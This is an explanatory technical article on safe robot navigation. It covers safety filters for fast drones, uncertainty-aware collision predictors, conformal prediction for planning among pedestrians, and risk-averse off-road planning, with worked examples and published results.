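It remains to choose a command. The filter converts the network's output into an acceleration, a_raw, and looks for the acceleration a that minimises ½|a − a_raw|² within the limit. Engineers call this a quadratic program. With a single limit it has an exact answer. Write A for 2r and b for the right-hand side of the limit. If A·a_raw ≥ b, the command stands. Otherwise the filter applies

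a* = a_raw + A(b − A·a_raw)/|A|².

Since A points from the obstacle to the drone, the correction pushes the drone directly away from the obstacle and leaves the rest of the command unchanged. The calculation took 91 microseconds on average and at most 385, out of the 10,000 available in each control step.

### The rule at three speeds

Suppose a drone is flying at 5 metres per second straight at a tree 3 metres away, with r_safe = 0.5 metres and, for illustration, α₁ = 8 and α₀ = 16. Then p and q are both 4, B = 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, and Ḃ = 2 × 3 × (−5) = −30. The limit becomes 6a ≥ −50 + 240 − 140 = 50, so the filter requires at least 8.3 m/s² of braking. If the network had commanded 2 m/s² towards the tree and 1 m/s² sideways, the filter would replace the 2 m/s² with 8.3 m/s² away from the tree and leave the sideways part unchanged.

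| Closing speed | Ḃ | Ḃ + 4B | What the limit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | −18 | 17 | No braking; the drone may speed up by as much as 2.3 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | −30 | 5 | At least 8.3 m/s² of braking |
| 7 m/s | −42 | −7 | At least 16.3 m/s² of braking, but without a guarantee |

At 7 metres per second, ψ = Ḃ + 4B is already negative, so the proof no longer applies, but steady braking at 9.8 m/s² would still stop the drone half a metre from the tree. If the drone followed the formula exactly, braking at 16.3 m/s² at first, it would come only about 4 millimetres inside the protected distance.

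That braking is hard to achieve. A quadrotor brakes by tilting backwards. To brake at 16.3 m/s² without losing height, it has to tilt about 59 degrees and produce nearly twice its weight in thrust. The formula assumes that it does so instantly. The tilt also points a forward-facing camera at the sky.

Avoiding this requires detecting the tree early. With these coefficients, the proof covers a drone flying at 7 metres per second only if the filter detects the tree from at least 3.6 metres away. At 9 metres per second, the distance rises to 4.6 metres.

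### How much the filter helped

Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of the system in eight simulated scenes full of poles, frames and slanted cylinders. The scenes were not used in training. Each version made 50 runs per scene at each target speed, or 400 runs per speed.

| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for straight-line progress | 51.75% | 35% | 21.25% | 0% |
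| Reward for progress along the shortest route | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Shortest-route and safety rewards | 84.5% | 94% | 52.25% | 37.25% |
| Shortest-route and safety rewards, plus the filter | 88.75% | 100% | 75% | 47.5% |

At 5 metres per second the filter eliminated all 24 failures. At 7 it cut them from 191 to 100, and at 9 only from 251 to 210. The filter removed the smallest share of failures at the highest speed, which fits the arithmetic above. The safety reward, which helped a lot at 3 and 5 metres per second, seems to have done slight harm at 7 and 9.

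In a benchmark against four other systems on a larger set of 16 scenes, the full system did not repeat its perfect score at 5 metres per second, succeeding in 96.25% of 160 runs (six failures). It succeeded in 96.88% of runs at 3 metres per second, 73.75% at 7 and 56.88% at 9. Ego-Planner, a conventional planner that builds a map as it flies, succeeded in 70.62% of runs at 3 metres per second and almost none at higher speeds. The closest competitor was DiffPhys, a learned controller, which succeeded in 51.25% of runs at the 9 metres per second setting. That is only nine fewer successful runs out of 160, but DiffPhys actually flew at about 3 metres per second, whereas the Zhejiang drone averaged 7.58 on its successful runs.

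The benchmark is less fair to NavRL, another learned controller, which scored 43.12% at 3 metres per second and 5% or less at higher speeds. A different team, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), limited NavRL to 2 metres per second because of its sensing in the comparison they ran for *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*.

In complex simulated scenes the filter corrected 13.06% of control steps, or about 13 commands per second, so it intervenes regularly rather than only in emergencies. The network trained without the filter, so in flight it encounters situations that arise only because the filter altered its commands. Zhang and colleagues don't measure whether this causes errors.

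In real indoor tests, the drone failed in four of 120 flights. It flew ten times at each of three speeds in each of four increasingly cluttered layouts. One failure happened at 5 metres per second and three at 7, all in the two most cluttered layouts. Outdoors, a version trained with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit flew more than 35 metres through a forest at an average of 7 metres per second, with a peak of 7.5. These results are better than the simulated ones at similar speeds, probably because the real courses were easier.

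### Obstacles outside the picture

The filter calculates r from the depth camera's point cloud, so an obstacle with no points in the cloud has no effect on r. The camera faces forward, but a quadrotor can accelerate in any direction, so a correction that pushes the drone away from one obstacle may push it into another outside the camera's view.

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) flew a drone with a learned controller through simulated forests, using a camera that covers 73 degrees horizontally. Across the evaluations, 26% to 36% of the controller's decisions were blind, meaning that the commanded direction lay outside the camera's view or the depth reading there was invalid. In a pilot test of the first filter, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the filter was flying the drone, and eight of those 10 were collisions with obstacles beside or behind the camera.

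Lee's later version keeps a memory of measured points for 15 seconds, limits movement outside the camera's view, and backs the drone out along the path it flew when it gets too close to an obstacle. On 180 missions, crashes fell from 72.2% to 22.2% and successes rose from 21.1% to 52.2%. Lee states that this filter has no formal guarantee.

The filter can brake too late even for an obstacle in view, because the formula that Zhang and colleagues publish uses only the nearest point in the cloud. Suppose the drone flies along a wall 1 metre to its side, towards a tree. If the software follows the formula literally, the wall remains the nearest obstacle until the tree is 1 metre away. At 5 metres per second, with the coefficients used above, the formula then gives 9 m/s² of braking, but stopping half a metre short of the tree takes 25 m/s². Rahmadiansah avoids this by giving every obstacle within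 3.5 metres its own limit.

In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) try to solve the problem in training, without a filter. They attribute most collisions in tight clutter to the drone flying where its camera does not cover, either because it points one way and travels another or because it swings sideways around an obstacle. They added three terms to an existing controller's training objective. One rewards turning the camera towards the route ahead, one penalises sideways flight, and one penalises speed near obstacles, whatever the direction.

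In 18 simulated test scenarios, with 2,304 flights per controller, the new controller raised the success rate from 90.3% to 97.1% and cut the collision rate from 8.2% to 2.9%. It also flew faster, averaging 3.39 metres per second against 2.24. But it had been trained over a wider range of speeds, so Azad and colleagues reran four scenarios with equal speed commands, adding only the penalty on speed near obstacles. In this comparison, collisions fell from 8.4% to 2.6%.

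That control weakens the camera explanation, because this penalty doesn't align the camera with the direction of travel, yet it produced about as large a gain by itself. The result is still compatible with the explanation, since slowing down near obstacles gives the drone more time to react to whatever enters its view, but it doesn't test the explanation. Azad and colleagues did not try the other two terms separately. They also acknowledge a mismatch in the training, where the penalties use exact distances in all directions but the camera covers only 89 degrees.

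### Braking that the drone cannot deliver

Zhang and colleagues' optimisation has no thrust limit, so it always finds an acceleration, but the drone may be unable to produce it. If the limit is added, there may be no command that satisfies the safety rule and that the motors can produce. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive ways to check for such conflicts in advance, but only for systems with linear equations of motion.

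Rahmadiansah's simulations show that the protection can fail abruptly. With a maximum acceleration of 0.75 m/s², a drone flying past three obstacles stayed outside every protected zone. With a maximum of 0.5 m/s², the filter found no allowed command at 352 time steps, and the drone went 1.4 metres into a protected zone. This run also followed the planned route more closely than any run with stronger acceleration, because the route went through the obstacles.

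The successful runs cleared the protected zones by a millimetre or less, because the filter changes the command as little as possible and so lets the drone fly right along the boundary. The protected distance therefore has to be large enough to cover every error in sensing and control. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes hardware tests in which the barrier value briefly became negative, and only the extra physical margin prevented a collision while the filter brought the value back to a safe level.

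Delay adds to these errors, because a quadrotor has to rotate before it can accelerate in a new direction. *FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, 2026) reports that a filter that assumes instant acceleration can satisfy its rule in the calculation while the real drone violates it, and that the gap grows with speed. The paper's alternative includes the drone's rotation and motor limits in the rule, and simulates a backup manoeuvre ahead of time to use if the optimisation has no solution.

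*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, İdikut and colleagues, 2026) also includes rotation, which requires differentiating B four times instead of twice. The simulated drone had no collisions in 300 cluttered environments. The 3/n rule for trials without a failure puts the collision rate below about 1% in environments like these. However, the filter received the exact position of every obstacle, and a motion-capture system tracked the drone in the three real flights. The result is good evidence for the mathematics, but little evidence of how safe a drone would be if it had to detect obstacles itself.

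### Safe but stuck

Ames and colleagues distinguish safety, which means bad things do not happen, from liveness, which means good things eventually happen. The barrier function concerns only safety, so a drone hovering in front of a tree satisfies the rule, at least until its battery runs low.

If the goal lies directly behind the tree, the network may command the drone to fly straight ahead. The filter cancels the forward motion, and because the command has no sideways part, the drone stops instead of flying around the tree. Liu and colleagues' drone stopped this way in 11% to 16% of runs, depending on the number of obstacles. In Lee's tests, the improved filter raised the share of missions that ran out of time from 2.8% to 23.3%, so many of the avoided crashes became timeouts.

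Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their lower success rate at 3 metres per second (88.75%) than at 5 (100%). At low speed the network's commands are small, so a correction of a given size can cancel the forward motion, and the drone also spends longer near dead ends. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the drone also did worse at 3 metres per second than at 5 without it (84.5% against 94%). The team's tables give only success rates and speeds, so it is unclear how many failures were collisions.

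### Moving obstacles

The formula Ḃ = 2r·v assumes that the obstacle stands still. If the tree in the example were a cyclist riding towards the drone at 2 m/s while the drone flew at 5 m/s, the closing speed would be 7 m/s and the required braking 16.3 m/s². A filter that uses only the drone's own velocity would still compute 8.3 m/s². *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) points out the same weakness in an earlier filter that used depth images without a history, since one depth image contains no information about speed.

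The Zhejiang drone succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated runs among dense moving obstacles. It failed mainly because obstacles approached through the camera's blind spots. The drone also passed all ten real tests against a moving obstacle, but the obstacle was slow (0.5 metres per second), and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

ClearNav's training terms helped less among moving obstacles than among fixed ones. Success rose from 64.0% to 73.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A separate test examined the penalty on speed near obstacles, with traffic crossing at 5 metres per second. Controllers trained with and without the penalty both succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs. Azad and colleagues note that slowing down can be the wrong response to a fast-approaching obstacle.

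Mei and colleagues instead train the network to predict where a collision is likely. The simulator gives the position p and velocity v of each obstacle relative to the drone. If both keep their course, they are closest at time t = −(p·v)/|v|², and the distance d between them at that moment follows directly. If d is below a safe distance r_safe, the risk is

e^(−αt) × (1 − d/r_safe)²,

where α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the risk fades for more distant times. With α = 1 and r_safe = 1 metre, an obstacle on course for a direct hit in one second has a risk of 0.37. One that will pass half a metre away in one second has a risk of 0.09.

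During training, the network learns to estimate this risk for 34 horizontal directions from the last 15 depth images, and it uses the estimates to choose a velocity. In flight it needs only the camera, the drone's velocity and the position of the goal. In a simulated corridor with 10 fixed and 10 moving obstacles, the drone succeeded in 95% of runs. With 25 of each, it succeeded in 55%, compared with 40% for a version trained without the risk estimates. Among 35 moving obstacles, the success rates were 50% with the estimates and 30% without. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the differences between the two versions are three and four flights.

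Mei and colleagues also flew a real drone among walking people. When a pedestrian stepped out from a hidden spot, the drone braked to a hover and then flew around them. They do not give a success rate for these flights. They list the blind spots of the forward-facing camera and the assumption of constant velocity as unsolved problems.

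## A ground robot that slows down when its collision predictor is unsure

The drone's safety filter uses measured distances. An ordinary camera doesn't measure distance, but a neural network can estimate the probability of a collision directly from the camera's images. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built such a predictor for a quadrotor and a small car, and made both vehicles slow down when its estimates were uncertain.

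They wanted to make training safer. A robot has to experience collisions to learn to predict them, and a fast collision can wreck it. If the robot moves slowly wherever its predictor is unreliable, its early collisions do little damage, and it can speed up as the predictor improves.

### Ensembles and dropout

The predictor takes a small greyscale image and a planned sequence of commands, and outputs the probability that the robot will hit something in the next one to two seconds. That number alone does not reveal epistemic uncertainty, because a network can output 1% for a scene unlike anything in its training data. Kahn and colleagues combined two ways of estimating the uncertainty. Bootstrapping trains several networks:

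1. From N recorded examples, draw N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some examples then appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat this to make several datasets, and train a separate network on each, starting from different random weights.
3. Give every network the same new image and commands, and compare the outputs.

Engineers call such a group of networks an ensemble. The networks tend to agree on common situations, because every dataset contains many examples of them. In rare situations the data constrain them less, so their outputs tend to differ.

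Monte Carlo dropout also estimates uncertainty, but with a single network. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, which stops the network from depending too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and measures how much the outputs vary. This takes less computation than training an ensemble, but it underestimates the uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues combined dropout with an ensemble of 50 networks in simulation, but used only five networks on the real vehicles, which had to compute in real time.

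### From disagreement to speed

Suppose five networks estimate the probability of a collision at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.155. A cautious planner can use the mean plus λ times the standard deviation, where the designer chooses λ. It would then act as if the probability were 0.355 with λ = 1, or 0.51 with λ = 2. If all five networks had estimated 0.2, the standard deviation would be zero and the planner would use 0.2 for any λ.

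Kahn and colleagues add the spread one step earlier, to the raw scores f that the networks compute before a logistic function L turns them into probabilities:

P = L(mean of f + λ × spread of f), where L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

For the same five networks, this gives 17% with λ = 0, 32% with λ = 1 and 53% with λ = 2. The order of adding the spread and applying the logistic function matters most when the probabilities are near zero, where the function is almost flat. Three networks with raw scores of −11, −8 and −5 disagree a lot, but all three output a probability below 1%. Adding twice the spread of the probabilities to their mean gives 0.9%, while doing the same with the raw scores and then applying the logistic function gives 4.3%.

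The planner multiplies P by the square of the robot's speed to get the cost of a possible collision, and adds a cost for failing at the task. It compares a fixed list of manoeuvres (190 for the quadrotor, 49 for the car), carries out the first command of the one with the lowest total cost, and then repeats the comparison. As a simplified example, suppose the task cost is the shortfall from a target speed of 1.6 metres per second and P is the same at every speed. The total cost is then lowest at a speed of 1/(2P), or at the target speed if that is lower. With the five networks above, the robot would drive at 1.6 metres per second with λ = 0, at 1.5 with λ = 1 and at 0.9 with λ = 2.

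In simulation, a quadrotor learned to fly past a single pillar at a target speed of 0.5 metres per second. With λ = 0, it nearly reached that speed but collided at high speed while learning. Higher values of λ made its collisions slower but its learning longer, and with the highest values it never reached its best performance.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether the drone crashed more gently just because it always flew slowly by replacing the spread with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone slower but did not make training safer. A constant of 100 made training safer but left the drone much worse at its task. This is the best evidence in the paper that the spread carries information about the drone's surroundings.

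The real-world tests were small. A Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotor learned to fly around one obstacle, and a human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent. Over five repeats, λ = 2 led to substantially fewer crashes than λ = 0, but the drone flew slower than it needed to. A one-tenth-scale car learned from about 15 minutes of driving and could crash at full speed. It had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second with λ = 1 than with λ = 0, and both versions finished nearly 70% of their runs without a collision. Each version had only two repeats, so the 13% difference may be due to chance.

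### When an unfamiliar scene is harmless

The networks in an ensemble all learn from the same kind of data, so in a new kind of place they can all make the same wrong prediction. A novelty detector, which measures how much a new image differs from the training images, could flag such places, but McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* that it makes a robot too cautious. A robot that learned to drive under white ceilings might drive just as well under black ones, yet a novelty detector would raise an alarm in every corridor with a black ceiling.

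Their alternative measures whether the unfamiliar details change the collision prediction. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress and redraw images. Because the autoencoder learns only from the training images, its output tends to look like them.

1. The encoder compresses the new image into a probability distribution over 32 numbers, and the software draws several sets of numbers from it.
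2. The decoder turns each set into an image that resembles the training data.
3. The collision predictor, with its own ensemble or dropout variation, estimates the time to a collision from each redrawn image.
4. The software computes the mean μ and the spread σ of these estimates, and calls a person to take over if μ − βσ is below 2 seconds.

The constant β sets how cautious the robot is. With β = 2 and a mean estimate of 4 seconds, the robot drives on if the spread is 0.5 seconds but calls for help if it is 1.5. The estimates barely change when a black ceiling is drawn as white or grey, but they diverge when a traffic cone is drawn as a different object each time.

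McAllister and colleagues evaluated this on recordings from a small car. They trained on 53,018 short drives in one building and tested on 29,138 in another. They assumed that a person who takes over always prevents the crash. The table gives the share of crashes averted when the car drives itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
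| Single network | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Single network, redrawn images | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble, redrawn images | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

Stopping the car based on the novelty score worked worse than stopping it at random, which would avert about half of the crashes if the car stopped half of the time. The scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably and contained little information about collisions. These results strongly support the objection to novelty detectors.

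The evidence that redrawing the images helps is weaker. It improved results by one or two percentage points at the lower levels of autonomy, and by up to seven points for a network with dropout. At 90% autonomy it made almost no difference, and the ensemble did slightly worse with it. An operator who wanted 90% autonomy would benefit mainly from the ensemble, and would still have about a third of the crashes. The encoder is also a neural network and may fail on unfamiliar images, and McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guarantee.

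### Driving around the unfamiliar part

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, locate the unfamiliar part of the image so that the robot can avoid it. They start with a score for the whole image, which they call competency. It estimates the probability that the perception network's answer is right, using a lower bound:

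P(right) ≥ P(right, if the image is familiar) × P(the image is familiar).

The network's softmax output gives the first factor. For the second, an autoencoder reconstructs the image, and the software compares the reconstruction error with the usual errors on familiar images. If the factors are 0.95 and 0.2, the score is their product, 0.19, which is low even though the network is confident.

To map competency, the software divides the image into segments, hides each in turn, and has another network fill it in from its surroundings. A large error marks the segment as unfamiliar and gives it a low competency score. The planner then samples possible paths, discards any that cross a low-scoring segment, and picks the remaining path that makes the most progress. If no path remains, the robot backs up and turns.

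Pohland and Tomlin ran each of six controllers 50 times in a simulated lunar landscape containing astronauts, ladders and a habitat, none of which appeared in the training images. Without competency scores, the vehicle collided in 70% of runs. With only the whole-image score, it collided in 4% but reached its goal in just 10%, because it backed up and turned whenever the score fell. The planner that used both the score and the map also collided in 4% of runs but always reached the goal.

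The remaining collisions have two causes. First, the camera has a narrow view and the software has no memory, so the vehicle can hit things it no longer sees, as the drones did. Second, the competency estimates contain errors. The planner also avoids every unfamiliar region, including harmless ones, whereas McAllister and colleagues' method would ignore an odd patch of ground that did not affect the prediction.

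### Three uncertainties at a junction

A moving vehicle adds uncertainty about what its driver will do. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, pass three kinds of uncertainty to one planner for a robot that crosses a junction without traffic lights. Their estimates come from classical filters, algorithms that combine a model of motion with noisy measurements, and not from neural networks. An engineer can therefore inspect each number. The software works in five steps:

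1. Intent. Three filters track the other vehicle, one assuming that it goes straight, one that it turns left and one that it turns right. The better a filter predicts the measurements, the more probability its manoeuvre gets.
2. Forecast. For each manoeuvre, the software predicts the vehicle's path along the road, with an ellipse of uncertainty around each future position.
3. Position. It adds the uncertainty about the robot's own location to that ellipse.
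4. Collision probability. It finds the moment when the two vehicles come closest and computes P = 1 − Φ(d/σ). Here d is the expected gap, σ is the combined uncertainty in the direction between the vehicles, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
5. Decision. If P exceeds 1% for the most likely manoeuvre, the software marks the area that the other vehicle will sweep through and gives the robot a rectangle of its lane that ends before it. The planner aims for a point inside the rectangle, and a control barrier function, as in the drone's filter, keeps the robot from leaving it.

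With an expected gap of 20 centimetres and an uncertainty of 10 centimetres, P is 2.3% and the robot yields. If the uncertainty falls to 8 centimetres, P is 0.6% and the robot may use the whole lane.

Xu and colleagues compared this planner with two others. The deterministic planner treats a single forecast as certain. The chance-constrained planner requires at least a 99% probability of a safe gap at each future step, which means keeping an extra distance of 2.33σ. The uncertainty σ grows with each step into the future. If it grows from 10 to 50 centimetres, the extra distance grows from 23 centimetres to 1.17 metres. The lane may not have that much room, and then no plan satisfies the constraint.

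Each planner crossed a simulated four-way junction 100 times, with the other vehicle choosing its manoeuvre at random. The crossing times include only successful runs.

| Planner | Collisions | Crossed without collision | Cycles with no solution | Mean crossing time | Computing time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 36% | 64% | 0% | 7.7 s | 18.0 ms |
| Chance-constrained | 10% | 58% | 14.2% | 11.9 s | 22.6 ms |
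| Xu and colleagues | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11.9 s | 12.7 ms |

By the 3/n rule, 100 runs without a collision put the collision rate below about 3% per crossing. That bound is too weak for road use, since a car that crossed ten junctions a day at a 3% rate would crash about twice a week. The runs do show that the new planner beat the other two in this simulation. If it and the chance-constrained planner had the same true collision rate, the probability that the chance-constrained planner had all ten collisions would be less than one in a thousand.

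The baselines were fairly weak, however. The deterministic planner assumes that the other vehicle continues in a straight line, and 35 of its 36 collisions happened when that vehicle turned left. Much of the gap therefore comes from ignoring turns, and a planner could account for turns without modelling uncertainty. When the chance-constrained planner found no solution, it repeated its last workable command, which caused most of its collisions. Braking instead might have prevented some of them. The simulated measurement noise also followed the normal distribution that the collision formula assumes.

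Xu and colleagues also removed each source of uncertainty one at a time. The collision rate rose to 29% with a randomly chosen intent, 9% with straight-line forecasts, and 5% when the software had almost perfect position measurements and so underestimated the risk. The 29% overstates the value of knowing that intent is uncertain, because the random intent was given 100% confidence and was wrong two times in three.

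The guarantee that the planner always finds a solution has the same gap as the drone's filter, because the published formula for the barrier function doesn't limit acceleration. Another risk is that the software acts only on the most likely manoeuvre. If going straight is harmless and 70% likely, it ignores a dangerous left turn that is 30% likely. Xu and colleagues expect the position uncertainty to grow when the intent is unclear, which would make the robot more cautious.

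They then drove two Jackals, small four-wheeled robots, through a 3-by-3-metre junction. The robot under test crossed without a collision whether the other went straight, turned left or turned right, with gaps of 9, 26 and 61 centimetres respectively. In another run the other robot zigzagged, a movement that none of the three filters models. The intent probabilities fluctuated, the software kept the permitted rectangle small, and the robot waited and then crossed safely. These runs show that the software works in real time on physical robots. They don't test perception, because a motion-capture system measured both robots' positions.

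### Conformal prediction

The formula for P is right only if forecast errors follow a normal distribution, an assumption that conformal prediction doesn't need. Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any forecaster to compute a radius that should contain the next error with a chosen probability.

Suppose engineers have 99 recorded errors from a pedestrian forecaster and want 90% coverage. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the radius, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the 90th recorded error is at least 90%. This requires only that the errors be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

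Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built this into a planner for a self-driving car. The car must keep its safety distance plus the radius from every predicted position. To get 95% coverage over a 30-step trip, they divide the permitted 5% failure rate by 30, so each step may fail 0.17% of the time. With 1,500 recorded trajectories, the radius at each step is then the second-largest error at that step.

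In the CARLA driving simulator, the car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 trips, while the theorem allows five. The theorem does not strictly cover this test, because the trips lasted 60 steps, the planner could loosen the distance rule when it found no solution, and it used the smallest radius from several time steps. The coverage is also an average over all trips, so it could be 95% overall and much lower in one kind of situation, such as children leaving a school.

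*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), like *Competency-Aware Planning*, deals with unfamiliar surroundings. It applies conformal prediction to errors in a map that labels objects, so that a robot completes its missions at a success rate the user sets.

### When people react to the robot

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car does not change how pedestrians walk. If it does, the recorded errors no longer represent the next one, so the guarantee fails. A cautious planner can cause this by leaving more room, which changes how people move around the robot. Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an "endogenous distribution shift" in *Who Moved My Distribution?*

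In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecaster that ignored this reaction. When the radius of the predicted area was set from recordings without interaction, coverage fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. The guarantee therefore no longer holds, although a pedestrian who leaves the predicted area by backing away is not necessarily in danger.

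The remedy is to start with a very large radius and reduce it gradually, recording new trajectories after each change. Each new radius is q, the radius measured from those trajectories, plus the most that people's paths could shift because the robot's plan changed. When q is smaller than the old radius r, this gives (q + κr)/(1 + κ), where κ measures how strongly a change in radius affects people's movements. In a test with simulated drones, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. In the car simulation, the final radius was about 44% larger than the one without interaction, and coverage stayed at the target. The guarantee requires a safe starting radius, many recordings per change (1,000 for the car, 200 for the drones), and an upper limit on how strongly people react, which is easy to set for simulated pedestrians but hard to establish for real ones.

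*When Environments Shift* (2026) extends the guarantee to new conditions that the robot can observe, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. Other methods adjust the radius while the robot is moving. If the target is for 90% of forecasts to hit, the software might add 45 centimetres after each miss and subtract 5 after each hit, so the radius stays the same on average when one forecast in ten misses.

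*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this on a four-legged robot. The planner treats the radius as a preference when it proposes a path, and a separate check tests the path against the radius. If the path fails, the robot tries holding still, slowing down or turning while braking. If those fail too, it brakes anyway, and the software records that the robot had no certified option.

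The guarantee limits only the long-run share of moments when the robot is too close to someone. The limit is the target miss rate, plus the share of moments when the tracker missed a person or no option passed the check, plus a term that shrinks slowly. With an illustrative scaling constant of 1, the last term is 0.23 after 1,000 steps and 0.11 after a million. The misses can also cluster, for example when a train arrives and the crowd suddenly changes direction.

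*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circles with ellipses, which stretch in the directions where forecasts have been least accurate. It also trains the robot to reduce the penalties in its worst 5% of runs, as measured by conditional value-at-risk. In simulated crowds with unfamiliar movement patterns, the robot's collision rate was 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than with the best earlier methods. The ellipses covered 60% less area than adaptive circles and contained the pedestrians more often. But the software caps their size, so they are not guaranteed to contain pedestrians as often as intended, especially when the crowd moves in unfamiliar ways.

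## An off-road vehicle that plans for bad outcomes as well as average ones

On a road, a car can treat almost anything that sticks up as an obstacle. This does not work off-road, where tall grass is harmless but a flat mud puddle can trap a vehicle. Off-road software therefore estimates traversability, which is how difficult or dangerous it would be to drive over each patch of ground. Laser scanners measure the shape of the ground, and cameras show what covers it.

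A network can learn these estimates from the vehicle's own driving. The software stores how a patch of ground looked from a distance, then records what happened when the vehicle crossed it, such as how much the wheels slipped. That record becomes the training label, so no one has to annotate images by hand. However, labels exist only for ground the vehicle has crossed, so they leave out terrain too dangerous to drive over, such as cliff edges.

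### The average of the worst outcomes

Suppose path A always takes 10 seconds. Path B takes 8 seconds nine times in ten and 20 seconds once in ten, when the vehicle gets caught in a bush. Path B averages 9.2 seconds, so a planner that minimises average time picks B.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. The user chooses what share of outcomes to count as the worst. For B, the worst fifth consists of the 10% of trips that take 20 seconds and another 10% that take 8, so the average is 14 seconds. For A it is 10 seconds, so a planner that minimises CVaR over the worst fifth picks A. It would pick A for any share below 60% and B for any share above that.

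The usual formula, for a cost R and a share s, is

CVaR = the minimum over z of [z + E(max(R − z, 0))/s],

where E is the expected value. For path B with s = 0.2, the minimum is at z = 8, which gives 8 + (0.1 × 12)/0.2 = 14. Some papers state the level as the share that they average (0.2 here) and others as the share that they leave out (0.8).

A simpler approach limits the probability of a bad outcome, as the chance-constrained planner at the junction did, but it doesn't account for how bad the outcome is. Path B takes longer than 8 seconds 10% of the time, whether the bad trip lasts 20 seconds or 20 minutes, but its CVaR rises with the length of the bad trip.

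### Hand-written costs in caves and mines

*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) applied CVaR to robots in rough terrain, with costs that engineers wrote by hand. The software merges laser scans into a grid of ground heights and estimates the uncertainty of each height, which is larger where there are few measurements. It then computes costs from features such as slopes, steps between neighbouring cells and the distance to obstacles. The planner uses the CVaR of those costs to find a long route, then works out a detailed manoeuvre for the next few metres. If no manoeuvre meets the risk limit, the software relaxes the limit and adds a penalty, so the robot keeps moving but may exceed the original limit.

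The team ran the system on wheeled and four-legged robots in an abandoned subway and a lava tube. *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper with the same short title, describes later tests in a cave, a mine and the Kentucky cavern that hosted the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition run by a US military research agency. It also adds recovery manoeuvres for a robot already in a bad position, such as tilted on rubble. The planner then accepts smaller safety margins to get the robot out.

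### Learning how much evidence there is

A robot that rates terrain only by its shape treats tall grass like a wall. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a network to predict traction, defined as the speed a robot achieves divided by the speed its software commands. A robot that moves at 0.6 metres per second when commanded to move at 1 metre per second has a traction of 0.6. Two bushes that look the same may give very different values, so the network outputs a probability for each of several traction ranges to capture this variation, called aleatoric uncertainty.

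Epistemic uncertainty needs something more. Ensembles or dropout could estimate it, but evidential learning needs only one pass through a single network:

1. The network reduces the heights and terrain types of a patch to a list of features, and predicts the traction probabilities p from them.
2. A second part of the network estimates how densely the training data cover features like these. The software multiplies this density by a constant to get n, the evidence, which works like a count of past observations.
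3. The software mixes the prediction with a prior, a distribution p₀ that applies before there is any evidence and counts as n₀ observations. The result is (n₀p₀ + np)/(n₀ + n).

Strictly, the output is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over distributions. The formula in step 3 gives its mean, and the total n₀ + n determines how tightly it concentrates around that mean. A patch can have even odds of good and bad traction because the robot has often met both on similar ground, or because it has little or no experience of such ground, and only the total distinguishes the two cases.

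EVORA's prior is flat, so on unfamiliar ground every traction range becomes about equally likely. The software also flags any patch with a lower density than any of the training terrain, and the planner adds a penalty for driving there. On familiar ground, the planner simulates each candidate route using the average of the lowest traction values.

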